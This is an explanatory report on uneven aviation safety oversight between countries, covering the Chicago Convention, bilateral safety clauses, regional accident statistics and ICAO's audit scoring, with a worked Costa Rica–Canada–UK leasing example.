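# Uneven aviation safety oversight between countries, and the ratings, inspections, bans and assistance used against it

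## Who is responsible for the safety of a foreign airline

Safety oversight means making aviation rules, licensing or certifying the people, companies and aircraft they cover, checking compliance, and acting on violations. Each country oversees its own airlines, aircraft and aviation staff through a national civil aviation authority. Some authorities do this much worse than others, but the airlines they supervise still fly abroad. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets minimum international aviation standards, and several governments have responded with audits, ratings, inspections of parked aircraft, bans, and help for struggling authorities. All of these measures operate within a 1944 treaty that leaves most of the checking to governments other than that of the country where the aircraft lands.

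### One flight, three governments

Suppose an airline with its head office in Costa Rica flies from San José to London. It leases the aircraft, without crew, from a company that keeps it registered in Canada. The pilots earned their licences in Costa Rica. This example is not a judgement of any real authority.

Canada is the state of registry, the country where the aircraft is registered, and is responsible for the aircraft's airworthiness. It must issue the certificate of airworthiness or formally accept one that another state issued. It must do the same for the pilots' licences, because under the treaty this duty depends on where the aircraft is registered, not where the airline is based. The Costa Rican pilots therefore need licences that Canada has issued or formally accepted to fly this aircraft.

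Costa Rica is the state of the operator, which ICAO's *Safety Oversight Manual* (2017) defines as the state where the operator has its principal place of business. The Costa Rican authority issues the air operator certificate (AOC), which permits an airline to carry passengers or cargo commercially. The authority is supposed to check that the airline can run flights safely, both before issuing the certificate and for as long as it stays valid. In a study of how economic liberalisation affects safety regulation, ICAO (2005) gave the state of the operator final responsibility for overseeing flight operations and the continuing competence of the crew. The airline itself must supervise its flights and arrange maintenance that satisfies Canada's airworthiness requirements.

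The United Kingdom, as the destination, decides whether the airline may fly there, and it may inspect the aircraft and its papers after landing. It does not issue any of the certificates involved.

Small commercial changes can shift these responsibilities from one country to another. If the Costa Rican airline had hired the aircraft together with its crew (a wet lease), the flight would generally operate under the AOC of the company that supplied them, and that company's home country would become the state of the operator. The responsible operator is the airline that flies the aircraft, even if another airline's name is on the ticket and the tail, so passengers might not notice the change.

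ICAO judged the rules for assigning responsibility "generally adequate" on paper, but admitted that in practice they can split it. For example, when a state of registry accepted a foreign pilot's licence, auditors sometimes found that the original licence and any restrictions on it were hard to trace, and that there were problems with extending the pilot's privileges to other aircraft types. Canada could reduce the split by transferring some of its duties to Costa Rica under Article 83 *bis*, which ICAO's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2000) lists among the amendments in force, but such transfers are voluntary.

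### What the Chicago Convention gives each state

The division of responsibility comes from the Chicago Convention, which governments signed on 7 December 1944 and which took effect on 4 April 1947. The Foreign Office's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1953) contains the official English text.

The Chicago Convention appears to give the destination state strong powers over foreign airlines. Article 1 recognises each state's "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over the airspace above its territory, and under Article 6 no scheduled international service may enter that airspace without the state's permission. Charter and other non-scheduled flights have more freedom under Article 5, although a state may still set conditions when they pick up or drop off paying passengers. Article 16 lets a state search foreign aircraft on landing or departure, without unreasonable delay, and inspect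 the documents that the Convention prescribes. Under Article 11, however, a state must apply its rules on the admission and operation of aircraft equally to the aircraft of all member states.

Articles 17 to 21 give every aircraft the nationality of the state that registers it. An aircraft can have only one valid registration at a time and must display its marks. Each state decides by its own laws which aircraft to register, and must supply information about a particular aircraft's registration and ownership when another state asks. Under Article 12, a state must also take measures to ensure that every aircraft carrying its mark obeys the local rules of flight wherever it is, so Canada remains responsible for the leased aircraft when it is in London.

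Articles 31 and 32 require the state of registry to issue an aircraft's certificate of airworthiness and its crew's licences. Article 33, the most important of the three for this report, requires other states to recognise those certificates and licences as valid, provided that the requirements behind them are "equal to or above the minimum standards" set under the Convention. Article 32 has a narrow exception that lets a state refuse, for flights over its own territory, a licence that another country gave to one of its citizens.

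The 1944 Chicago Convention built the system around the state where an aircraft is registered, and neither Article 33 nor any other part of the original text mentions air operator certificates (AOCs). The state of the operator acquired its role later, through Annex 6 (on the operation of aircraft) and Article 83 *bis*. The airline's home country now does most of the supervising, which makes the original treaty slightly ill-suited to an industry that leases many of its aircraft.

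ICAO sets the minimum standards. Article 37 of the Convention commits states to seek the highest practicable uniformity in their rules and makes ICAO responsible for adopting international standards and recommended practices, which it publishes as annexes to the Convention. The ICAO Council, its governing body of elected states, adopts them by a two-thirds vote, and the standards then take effect unless a majority of member states object.

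A state that cannot or will not follow a standard may lawfully depart from it, but Article 38 requires it to notify ICAO immediately of the difference between its own practice and the standard. The Council must then inform all other states. In a letter to member states, ICAO described its standards as having "conditional binding force", meaning that they bind a state except where it has notified a difference. Articles 39 and 40 apply the same approach to individual aircraft and pilots. If an aircraft fell short of an international airworthiness standard when its state certified it, the certificate must list the shortfalls, and the aircraft may enter another country only with that country's permission.

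The Convention deals quite well with shortfalls that a state admits to, because the destination state can read the notice or the endorsement and decide whether to accept them. It works badly when an authority reports no differences and copies the international standards into its law, but sends nobody to check that they are followed.

### Certificates that a destination cannot see behind

Article 33 lets an airline's home state certify its aircraft and pilots once for every country the airline serves. Without this mutual recognition, each of those countries would have to repeat the certification, and a small authority with a busy airport would have to do so for airlines from much of the world.

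The drawback is that the official in London sees a conclusion without the reasoning behind it. A certificate of airworthiness is supposed to mean that somebody in another country examined the aircraft, and an AOC that somebody looked into the airline's training, management and maintenance. But a careful authority and a careless one can issue documents with identical wording, so the official can't tell from the documents alone whether those checks were done properly.

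Inspecting an aircraft at a foreign airport gives limited evidence of whether it is safe. ICAO pointed out that a fault can make an aircraft temporarily unairworthy without cancelling its certificate. The operator has to catch such faults before each departure, and the inspector sees little of the habits that determine whether it does so reliably. In 2005 neither the Convention nor its annexes required an aircraft to carry a copy of its AOC, so an inspector could have trouble finding out which state was supposed to supervise the flight. ICAO suggested making the copy compulsory. Even when an aircraft arrives visibly damaged and the destination state detains it, that state must tell the state of registry at once and give it the information to judge whether the aircraft is airworthy.

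Recognition can do harm because not every authority meets the standards. ICAO's first round of audits, which covered 181 states between March 1999 and July 2004, found deficiencies in many of them. The ICAO manual attributes failures to implement ICAO's standards mainly to a lack of money, as authorities' budgets do not keep up with growing traffic and more complex systems. It also warns about governments that both own and regulate an airline or airport, and advises them to separate the two functions clearly.

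### What ICAO can do about it

ICAO writes the standards but has no power to withdraw an AOC or ground a fleet. Under Article 54, its Council reports breaches of the Convention to member states. If the offending state fails to act within a reasonable time after notice, the Council also reports the breach to the Assembly, the meeting of all members.

The Foreign Office text provides one route to something like a worldwide ban, and it is slow. Two or more states must first disagree about the Convention and fail to settle the dispute by negotiation. One of them then asks the Council to decide, and the losing side may appeal to an arbitral tribunal or an international court. If the Council afterwards finds that an airline is not conforming to the final decision, Article 87 obliges every member state to keep that airline out of its airspace. Under Article 88, states in default lose their votes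 in the Assembly and the Council. Even then, the member states themselves bar the airline, and it keeps its certificate until its own government withdraws it.

That seems a poor tool for an official who is worried about an aircraft on the tarmac now. Its designers had disputes between governments in mind.

### The safety clause in air services agreements

Governments have filled part of the gap through air services agreements, which are treaties, usually between two countries, that give each side's airlines the right to fly the routes between them. A new agreement between the United Kingdom and Costa Rica, signed on 13 November 2025, would cover the flight from San José. It was not yet in force when the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office published *Air Service Agreement* (2026) in September 2026.

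Under the agreement, each government nominates its airlines, and the other must authorise them without delay if they meet certain conditions. A Costa Rican airline must have its principal place of business in Costa Rica and hold a current Costa Rican AOC, and the Costa Rican authority must exercise "effective regulatory control" over it. Under a template agreement from ICAO, evidence of such control includes a valid AOC and a national oversight programme that complies with ICAO standards. Older agreements instead required citizens of the nominating country to substantially own and effectively control the airline. The most liberal version of the template drops this ownership requirement but keeps the one for regulatory control. The quality of the authority therefore matters more as countries let foreigners own their airlines.

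Under Article 12, the safety clause of the British–Costa Rican agreement, either side may ask at any time for consultations about the other's safety standards for aircrew, aircraft or their operation, and the two must meet within 30 days. If Britain then finds that Costa Rica does not effectively maintain and administer standards at least equal to ICAO's minimum, it notifies Costa Rica of the finding and of the steps it considers necessary. Costa Rica has 15 days to take appropriate action, or longer if the two agree. After that, Britain may revoke, suspend or limit the authorisation of Costa Rican airlines.

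Fifteen days is very little time to fix an aviation authority's problems. ICAO's template lets the parties set the period case by case. The short deadline probably matters most as leverage, since the complaining party can decide whether to extend it.

The clause also covers ramp inspections, which are short checks of an aircraft, its crew and its documents while it is parked between flights. Article 33 of the Chicago Convention makes recognition of a certificate depend on the *requirements* behind it, so a country with good laws and no enforcement could argue that its certificates still qualify. Under the bilateral clause, if Britain has serious concerns about how Costa Rica administers its standards, it may conclude that the requirements themselves fall short, and it then no longer has to recognise the certificates. Britain may draw the same conclusion if the airline's representative refuses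 to let the inspectors on board. Either side may also suspend an airline's authorisation without waiting for consultations when immediate action is essential to the safety of the airline's operation, but it must lift the suspension once the reason for it has gone.

Under this clause, a British official with doubts about the Costa Rican authority has a right to a meeting and a right to look at aircraft in Britain, but no right to watch the authority at work. The same agreement's security article provides for either government to request its own assessment of security measures on the other's territory, and the government receiving such a request should give it sympathetic consideration. The safety article has no similar provision.

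### The choices left to a destination

The few remaining options differ considerably in what the destination country learns and who bears the cost.

Asking for consultations is the mildest step a country can take when it doubts another country's safety oversight. It takes little effort and gives the other government a chance to explain itself, though the explanation comes from the party under suspicion.

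An audit goes further, because the destination's own experts examine how the foreign authority works. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American civil aviation authority, has a standing programme for this. According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, it assesses a country's ability to meet ICAO standards, not the ability of individual airlines. The standards apply to foreign carriers that fly to the United States or codeshare with an American airline, meaning that one airline sells seats on the other's flights. A country-wide assessment suits mutual recognition because the doubt is about the authority that issues the certificates, but it can disadvantage a good airline with a bad regulator.

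A destination country can inspect foreign aircraft when they arrive at its airports. These inspections give it facts about particular aircraft, but only those that fly there.

If the doubts persist, the destination country can restrict the airline's authorisation or ban the airline. Both are lawful in principle because a country has sovereignty over its airspace, subject to its bilateral agreements. A ban applies only in the banning country's airspace, so the airline may continue flying at home and to any country that still admits it, with the same certificate from the same authority.

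The remaining option is to help the country improve its oversight. If the ICAO manual is right that most failures are caused by a shortage of money, a government under pressure alone will often be unable to respond easily. After an assessment, the FAA offers to keep working with countries that ask for assistance. But assistance is slow, and an official who chooses it must still decide whether the aircraft from San José may land in the meantime.

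## Measuring and explaining the gap between world regions

The more airline safety varies between countries, the more carefully officials should check foreign airlines. The variation is large, with African airlines having about six times as many accidents per flight as the world average in 2025. It is harder to tell how much of this gap comes from poor oversight, because countries with weak aviation authorities also tend to differ from others in wealth, airports and the aircraft their airlines fly.

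### Four ways of counting

The MIT statistician Arnold Barnett pointed out in *Measure for Measure* (2007) that there is no consensus on how to measure the risk of flying. Four measures are relevant here, and each leaves something out.

The accident rate, the number of accidents per million flights, depends heavily on what counts as an accident. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, counts commercial flights by jets and turboprops of at least 5,700 kg. An event qualifies if it kills someone, destroys the aircraft, or causes major structural damage costing more than $1 million or 10 per cent of the aircraft's insured value, whichever is lower. A tail strike, in which the rear of the aircraft scrapes the runway, can therefore count as much as a crash with no survivors. IATA has not raised the $1 million threshold since 2005, so inflation has gradually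 brought milder accidents into the count. IATA also excludes aircraft that are shot down, so its report on 2024 left out the Azerbaijan Airlines aircraft brought down that December, although 38 people died.

The fatal accident rate excludes accidents in which nobody dies, such as tail strikes, but this leaves very few events. IATA counted only eight worldwide in 2025. An accident that kills one worker on the ground also counts the same as one that kills 241 people on board. The count also differs between sources. *Forty-five years of airline safety analysis*, by the aviation journalist David Learmount (2026), gives FlightGlobal's figures for 2025 as 11 fatal accidents and 420 deaths, while IATA's are 8 accidents and 394 deaths on board.

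IATA calculates fatality risk by adding up the proportion of people on board who died in each accident and dividing the total by the number of flights. A crash that kills everyone on board counts as 1, and one that kills a tenth of them counts as 0.1. The 2025 figure of 0.17 per million flights is equivalent to about one crash without survivors in every six million flights. The measure excludes people killed on the ground and isn't adjusted for aircraft size, so a crash that kills everyone on a small turboprop counts as much as one that kills everyone on a full Airbus A380.

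Death risk per boarding is the number of passengers killed divided by the number carried, or the chance that a randomly chosen passenger died on their flight. The measure accounts for aircraft size, but it also depends on how full the crashed aircraft happened to be, and one disaster can dominate the figure for a decade.

Barnett long preferred to measure death risk per flight, which resembles IATA's fatality risk. He changed his mind after finding that aircraft in fatal accidents between 2008 and 2017 had carried 62 passengers on average, against 102 on all scheduled flights. Counting by flight had therefore overstated the danger to the typical passenger. Barnett (2019) wrote in *Airline Safety* that it took him 40 years to recognize this.

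### IATA's figures for 2025

IATA assigns each accident to the region where the airline is registered, wherever the accident happened. Its Africa region excludes North Africa, which it groups with the Middle East. The Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS) consists of Russia and several other former Soviet republics. The fatality risks in the table come from IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026), and all rates are per million flights.

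| Region | Accidents in 2025 | Accident rate, 2025 | Accident rate, 2021–25 | Fatality risk, 2025 | Fatality risk, 2021–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 7 | 7.86 | 9.37 | 2.19 | 1.83 |
| CIS | 4 | 2.74 | 2.26 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 5 | 1.77 | 2.02 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| North America | 16 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Europe | 11 | 1.30 | 1.11 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Asia-Pacific | 6 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
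| Middle East and North Africa | 1 | 0.53 | 1.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| North Asia | 1 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| World | 51 | 1.32 | 1.27 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

Africa comes last on every measure, but the order of the other regions depends on which measure is used. North America had a higher accident rate than Asia-Pacific over the five years but a much lower fatality risk, because its accidents were mostly survivable. In 2025 the most common types of accident in North America were ground damage and tail strikes.

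The difference between airlines is also large. IATA's members had 0.72 accidents per million flights in 2025, and non-members had 3.09.

### What seven accidents can show

African airlines had seven accidents in 2025, a rate of 7.86 per million flights, which implies that they made only about 0.89 million flights. With so few flights, chance affects the rate a lot.

Statisticians usually model rare, independent events with the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count for a given underlying rate. They can also use it in reverse to find which rates are compatible with a count of seven. If Africa's expected number of accidents were 2.8 a year, it would have a 2.5 per cent chance of seven or more, and if the expected number were 14.4, it would have a 2.5 per cent chance of seven or fewer. Dividing 2.8 and 14.4 by 0.89 million flights gives a 95 per cent interval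 of roughly 3 to 16 accidents per million flights.

That range is very wide, but all of it is above the world rate of 1.32. If African airlines had been as safe as the world average, they would have had seven or more accidents in only about one year out of 4,500. The five-year average is more precise because it is based on around 40 accidents, which narrows the interval to roughly 7 to 13.

Year-to-year changes in a region's accident rate can be due to chance. IATA reported that Africa's rate "improved" from 12.13 in 2024 to 7.86 in 2025. The rates were based on 11 and 7 accidents. Even if safety had not changed, chance would produce a difference that large nearly half the time.

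IATA also revises its figures after publication. It first gave Africa's 2024 rate as 10.59, based on ten accidents, and a year later as 12.13, based on eleven. Its 2024 count for the CIS rose from no accidents to two, and the world rate from 1.13 to 1.42. IATA had revised its definition of an accident and its data on the number of flights, and it had warned that information from the CIS was limited. An official who compared the 2025 rate with the 2024 rate as first published would see changes that partly reflect these revisions.

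### Barnett's groups of countries

*Cross-National Differences in Aviation Safety Records* (Barnett, 2010) groups countries mainly by level of development instead of by region, and covers only passengers on scheduled flights. It found an average death risk of 1 in 3 million per flight between 2000 and 2007, but hardly any country was near that average. According to INFORMS's *Airline Passengers in Developing Countries Face 13 Times Risk of Crash* (2010), developing countries had 13 times the First World's risk, and even the more advanced among them had seven times that risk.

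Three years later, *Moving Up* (Barnett, 2013) compared the First World with 21 "advancing" countries, including Singapore, South Korea, Brazil, China and India, and with the remaining, least developed countries. Between 2000–2007 and 2008–2012, the risk per flight in the advancing countries fell from 1 in 2 million to 1 in 6.6 million. In the least developed countries it rose from 1 in 800,000 to 1 in 600,000, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

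The advancing countries still had three times the First World's risk per flight, but only 1.1 times its risk per boarding, because their fatal crashes mostly involved small aircraft. Barnett concluded that they had nearly caught up, but this did not hold once two more years of data were added. *World Airline Safety* (Barnett 2019) put the risk per boarding for 2008–2014 at 1 in 7 million for advancing countries and 1 in 25 million for the First World.

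The table shows the risk per boarding in Barnett's later work. The last column is the risk in the least safe group divided by the risk in the safest.

| Period | Safest group | Middle group | Least safe group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2014 | 1 in 25 million | 1 in 7 million | 1 in 1 million | 25 |
| 2008–2017, original groups | 1 in 28.8 million | 1 in 10.9 million | 1 in 1.3 million | 22 |
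| 2008–2017, revised groups | 1 in 33.2 million | 1 in 7.4 million | 1 in 1.2 million | 28 |
| 2018–2022 | about 1 in 80 million | about 1 in 80 million | about 1 in 2.2 million | 36.5 |

Barnett revised the groups after testing whether the countries within each had similar risks. The First World passed easily, with less variation than expected by chance, but the other two groups failed. China's risk was 1 in 79.6 million, about a tenth of that in the other advancing countries, and Eastern Europe had no passenger deaths, so he moved both to the safest group. The new groups describe the decade better, but sorting countries by their results also makes the groups look further apart, which explains some of the rise in the ratio from 22 to 28.

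Barnett and Jan Reig Torra published the latest version in 2024. According to MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, the first tier includes the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, Israel and China. The second has 20 members, including Brazil, India, Mexico, South Africa, South Korea, Turkey and the Gulf states of Bahrain, Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The third is all other countries, which together had 36.5 times as many deaths per boarding as the first tier.

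There is certainly a gap, but I would not read much into the exact ratio. The first two tiers had 153 passenger deaths between them in five years, 123 of them in one China Eastern crash in 2022. Without that crash, their combined risk would have been around 1 in 400 million, and the third tier's would have been nearly 200 times as high.

Risk in the third-tier countries also roughly halved, much as it did elsewhere, so they became safer without catching up. In an article on Barnett's previous study, MIT News noted that the higher-risk countries had a lower death rate than the leading aviation countries had a few decades earlier.

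### Aircraft, money and airports

Part of Africa's high accident rate comes from the aircraft its airlines use. Turboprops, which are propeller aircraft with turbine engines, had 4.08 accidents per million flights worldwide in 2025, compared with 1.03 for jets. IATA's figures imply that turboprops made about 37 per cent of African airlines' flights but less than 10 per cent of flights worldwide.

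If African jets and African turboprops had each matched the world rate for their type, Africa's overall rate would have been about 2.2 per million instead of 7.86. The mix of aircraft therefore accounts for about an eighth of the difference from the world average. This estimate may be too low, because "turboprop" covers both a modern airliner on a paved European runway and an old Antonov freighter on a rough one. But African jets alone had 5.37 accidents per million over the five years, against 0.98 for jets worldwide.

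African airlines had no on-board deaths in jets between 2021 and 2025, but the fatality risk in their turboprops was 4.12 per million flights, over five times the world figure for turboprops. The lack of jet deaths is weak evidence of low risk, because African airlines made only about 2.8 million jet flights in those years. Even with ten times the world's jet fatality risk, they would have had about a one in three chance of no deaths.

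Wealth helps a country pay for inspectors, radar, simulators and newer aircraft, but it was neither enough to make flying safe nor strictly necessary. In Barnett's 2000–2007 data, countries that had reached First World levels of income or life expectancy had almost the same risk as newly industrialised countries such as India and the Philippines, and a far higher risk than the First World. China later joined the safest group while it was still much poorer than most of the other members.

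Barnett once considered whether culture explained the gap. Surveys suggested that the advancing countries were closer to the least developed countries than to the First World in their deference to authority, which might make a co-pilot reluctant to challenge a captain. He became doubtful when the advancing countries' risk fell by a factor of 3.3 within a few years. South Korean airlines, the usual example in such discussions, had no passenger deaths between 2008 and 2012.

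Terrain, weather, airports and navigation aids are harder to assess. IATA found that airport facilities contributed to 16 per cent of accidents worldwide in 2025, and that rigid obstacles near runways had probably made some survivable accidents fatal. Runway excursions, in which an aircraft leaves the runway, were among the most common accidents in Africa. A poor runway, a thunderstorm or a badly flown approach could cause one, and IATA's regional rates do not adjust for any of these factors.

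Barnett also assigned each accident in 2000–2007 to the country where it happened, instead of the airline's home country, and got nearly identical results. This is probably only because most crashes happened in the airline's home country, where this method can't separate the effect of the airline from that of the airport and the weather. A better test would compare foreign and local airlines using the same airports.

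Fleet age has the same problem. IATA's list of accidents in 2025 includes an Antonov An-26 flown by Air Kasai and a de Havilland Buffalo flown by Trident Aviation, both designs that went out of production decades ago. But calculating an accident rate by age also requires the ages of all the aircraft that landed safely. Old aircraft can also be airworthy if maintained, so the effects of age and oversight are difficult to separate.

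### Good and bad airlines in the same region

The widest gap in IATA's data is within Africa. In 2025, IATA's African member airlines had 1.60 accidents per million flights (one accident in roughly 625,000 flights), while African non-members had 22.62 (six in roughly 265,000). If both groups were equally safe, a split this lopsided would occur in fewer than one year in 200, so it is unlikely to be luck.

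IATA members' lower rates don't show that membership makes an airline safe. Members have to pass IATA's own safety audit, which keeps out some bad airlines, and they fly relatively few turboprops. In Asia-Pacific, non-members even had the lower rate in 2025, at 0.50 against 1.08 for members.

Still, geography alone does not easily explain the split in Africa, since members and non-members fly in the same region. Differences in management are a plausible explanation. Khadivar, Fardnia and Walker studied one aspect of management by relating the quality of airlines' corporate governance to their accident rates in 70 countries between 1990 and 2016.

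I think the split fits an explanation based on oversight quite well, even though the same authority may supervise both kinds of airline. A well-managed airline can maintain its aircraft and train its pilots properly whether or not an inspector visits. The authority matters most for airlines that would not do this on their own, because a strong authority would make them improve or take away their AOC. Where authorities are weak, I would expect a few respectable airlines alongside some very dangerous ones.

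Accident investigations should explain much of the gap between regions, but IATA found published final reports for only seven of the 37 accidents in Africa between 2019 and 2023. That is 19 per cent, compared with 63 per cent worldwide. African operators also account for most of the accidents since 2018 that IATA could not categorise precisely, often because it lacked information.

The state where an accident happens has a duty to investigate it, so the missing reports are a failure by governments. But they are not a reliable sign of dangerous airlines. The CIS had the highest completion rate of any region, 81 per cent, and also the second-highest accident rate.

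### ICAO scores and accident rates

The most direct way to test the oversight explanation is to compare accidents with the quality of the authorities. ICAO measures that quality by "effective implementation", the percentage of applicable audit questions that a state answers satisfactorily.

The scores for Africa show countries with the right laws but too little checking, a case that the Chicago Convention handles badly. According to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*, states in Western and Central Africa averaged 83 per cent on primary aviation legislation in 2024, close to the 85 per cent in Europe and the North Atlantic. On surveillance, meaning continued checks on airlines and others after certification, they averaged 48 per cent, compared with 77 per cent in Europe and the North Atlantic. On resolving the safety problems they found, they averaged 36 per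 cent, compared with 70 per cent. Eastern and Southern Africa had a similar pattern.

In other regions, oversight scores match accident rates less closely. ICAO's Asia and Pacific region scored 63 per cent on surveillance, well below Europe, yet IATA's Asia-Pacific airlines had fewer accidents per flight than its European ones. This is partly because the two organisations draw their regions differently. ICAO's averages also weight all states equally, while accident rates mostly reflect the countries with the most flights.

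Comparisons between individual states are more useful. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, ICAO claimed in 2011 that effective implementation "was shown to correlate with accident rates". Spence's master's thesis at Purdue University, *International Standardization Compliance in Aviation* (2013), found that states that complied more fully with ICAO standards had lower fatality rates. The relationship remained statistically significant regardless of a state's wealth or the size of its commercial aviation.

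In a later journal version, *International standardization compliance in aviation*, Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues (2015) used negative binomial regression, which suits death counts because deaths come in large clusters and so vary more than the Poisson distribution allows. They again found that fatalities were associated with compliance, and also with GDP and population.

This is the best evidence here that oversight affects safety independently of national wealth, but adjusting for wealth does not adjust for terrain, airport conditions, aircraft mix or the quality of airline management. A competent government may also run both a good aviation authority and good airports, so the score may partly measure the quality of the government as a whole. Causation could also run the other way, if a bad crash prompts a state to strengthen its aviation authority.

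The data are another weakness. Barnett considers statistical tests based on numbers of deaths "all but useless", because a few large crashes dominate them. A negative binomial model allows for extra variation, but it can't make up for having so few crashes. Critics of the scores include Bills, Costello and Cattani (2025), who question ICAO's online compliance database in *Problematic international aviation safety data*. ICAO has also never audited Somalia, South Sudan or Yemen, so the data omit some of the states one would most like to include.

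ICAO's own evidence for the effect of its audits is weaker. It plotted the number of fatal accidents each year up to 2024 against a projection that applied the lowest fatal accident rate of 1975–1999 to later traffic. Actual accidents fell far below the projection after the audits began in 1999. But the projection assumes that nothing else would have made flying safer, and Barnett's figures show that the worldwide risk per boarding was already falling before the audits, from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 1.3 million in 1988–1997. ICAO also credits technology and other measures, and their effects cannot be separated from those of the audits in the chart.

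### How much of the gap is due to oversight

Weak oversight very probably causes some of the accidents. An authority that rarely inspects will miss an airline that skips maintenance, and one that cannot enforce its findings will let that airline keep flying. Africa's low scores for surveillance and enforcement, its wide spread between airlines and the association Spence found after allowing for wealth all support this conclusion.

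None of this evidence shows how much of the gap is due to weak oversight. The mix of aircraft explains perhaps an eighth of Africa's excess accident rate in 2025, but the rest includes not only the effects of poor oversight but also whatever airports, weather, old aircraft and bad management would have caused under a competent authority. Separating these causes would require countries whose oversight changed sharply while their mountains, runways and incomes stayed much the same. Studying bans and downgrades comes closer to that than comparing regional averages, though bans and downgrades also bring other changes.

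Regional rates are also a poor basis for deciding about a particular airline. IATA's African members had an accident rate of 1.60 in 2025, slightly below the 1.68 for all North American airlines, although one more accident among those African members would have doubled their rate. Excluding every African airline because of the regional rate would keep out some safe ones, and relying on the low average for Asia-Pacific could easily let in an unsafe one.

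## Auditing a country's aviation authority

The official in London can't judge from regional accident rates whether the authority in San José does its job. Somebody has to go there, ask for its files and compare them with ICAO's standards. The air services agreement doesn't give Britain the right to do this, but ICAO has done it in nearly all of its member states since 1999 through the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP), and every member government can read the results.

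### How the programme developed

ICAO started the audits after accidents rose through the late 1980s and 1990s, and it expected growing traffic to worsen the trend. At first its auditors looked only at aircraft operations, airworthiness and personnel licensing. In 2005 they added accident investigation, air navigation services (such as air traffic control) and airports.

In 2010 the ICAO Assembly decided to move to "continuous monitoring", which began in January 2013 after a two-year transition. ICAO now chooses which states to examine each year based on their previous results, how much aviation they have and their progress in fixing known problems. A full audit takes just under two weeks in the country. A validation mission is usually shorter and checks whether the state has corrected earlier faults. ICAO staff can also review a state's evidence from headquarters, but only on questions that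 don't require a visit, mostly those about laws, policies and written procedures.

States can still postpone an audit. The Assembly urges them to accept planned visits unless they have compelling reasons not to. States obtained ten postponements between 2022 and 2024. ICAO has since asked for at least 120 days' notice and invited states that cancel with less notice to pay the costs it can't recover. It can also respond to a postponement with a formal demand for information and, in serious cases, a safety warning.

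### The eight critical elements

ICAO divides a state's oversight system into eight "critical elements". A state must establish the first five and then carry out the last three. The table gives ICAO's world average for each element as a percentage. The examples of evidence are illustrative, based on ICAO's description of the elements and on faults its auditors often find.

| Critical element | What the state must do | What an auditor might ask to see | 2014 | 2024 |
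|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Primary aviation legislation | Pass a law under which the authority can supervise and enforce | The clause giving inspectors access to aircraft, premises and records | 73.9 | 78.3 |
| 2. Specific operating regulations | Turn ICAO's standards into detailed national rules | The procedure for updating the rules when ICAO amends an annex | 65.8 | 74.9 |
| 3. State system and functions | Set up an authority with enough money and staff | The calculation of how many inspectors it needs | 60.8 | 72.6 |
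| 4. Qualified technical personnel | Set minimum qualifications and train the staff | An inspector's training record | 48.5 | 63.2 |
| 5. Technical guidance, tools and safety-critical information | Equip inspectors and tell them how to work | The checklist for inspecting an airline's maintenance base | 63.8 | 71.7 |
| 6. Licensing, certification, authorisation and approval | Check people and companies before approving them | The file behind a recently issued AOC | 69.4 | 74.0 |
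| 7. Surveillance | Keep checking them afterwards | The year's inspection plan and the completed reports | 58.6 | 63.1 |
| 8. Resolution of safety issues | Get faults corrected, by enforcement if necessary | The record of one fault from discovery to correction | 55.1 | 57.1 |

Over the decade, scores rose by an average of 9.6 percentage points for the first five elements, which cover building an oversight system, but by only 3.7 points for the last three, which cover using it. The comparison is approximate because ICAO recalculates the scores whenever it revises its questions.

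### How ICAO calculates the score

Auditors work through a standard list of "protocol questions" (790 in the 2020 edition). Each question belongs to one critical element and one of eight audit areas: the six subjects above, legislation, and the organisation of the authority. Question 2.051, for example, is about whether the state has a mechanism to give each oversight authority enough money. The state has to supply the evidence, and if ICAO can't obtain enough of it, the answer is "not satisfactory".

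These answers produce the effective implementation score:

Effective implementation = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

ICAO leaves out questions that don't apply, such as those about aircraft design in a country that designs no aircraft. The rest count equally, and a half-finished reform earns no credit.

Suppose that 90 of the 790 questions don't apply to an invented country, which leaves 700. The split between the elements is also invented.

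| Elements | Applicable | Satisfactory | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws, regulations, organisation and guidance (1, 2, 3 and 5) | 400 | 372 | 93% |
| Qualified technical personnel (4) | 60 | 15 | 25% |
| Licensing and certification (6) | 140 | 126 | 90% |
| Surveillance (7) | 60 | 30 | 50% |
| Resolution of safety issues (8) | 40 | 17 | 43% |
| Total | 700 | 560 | 80% |

This authority's overall score of 80 per cent is well above the world average of about 69, but it has hardly any properly trained inspectors and does only half of what ICAO expects after issuing a certificate. There are so few questions about staff that if the country failed all 60, its score would still be 78 per cent.

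A single question under the third element covers whether the authority has *enough* staff, and it is worth a seventh of a percentage point in this example. The worldwide score on that question was only 41.71 per cent, according to ICAO's *Global Aviation Safety Plan* (2025). Similarly, in the real figures, airworthiness is the highest-scoring audit area, at 82.5 per cent, although only 40 per cent of states have a proper training programme for their airworthiness inspectors.

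ICAO has responded by giving each state two more scores. One covers only elements 6 to 8, and the other covers "priority" questions, where a failure may mean that the state can't find or fix dangerous faults. These help, but the first is still an average, which in the example would be 72 per cent because certification supplies more than half of the questions. An official should look at the separate elements, and preferably at the failed questions.

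### Findings and significant safety concerns

Each unsatisfactory answer produces one "finding", and the state then draws up a corrective action plan to remove the cause. According to Poland's Civil Aviation Authority, states enter their corrective actions and the supporting evidence in an online module. A plan alone doesn't raise the state's score. ICAO closes a finding only when the state has resolved every deficiency listed in it and ICAO has verified the evidence.

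A significant safety concern is much more serious than a finding. ICAO raises one when a state lets the holder of a licence, certificate or other approval keep using it without meeting the minimum requirements, and this creates an immediate risk to international aviation. An authority that fails to train its inspectors gets a finding, but if it also lets an airline fly without meeting the requirements for its AOC, ICAO may raise a significant safety concern. A state with a good score can therefore still receive one, and a low score alone isn't grounds for it. ICAO expects the state to take immediate measures against the danger, and then checks them.

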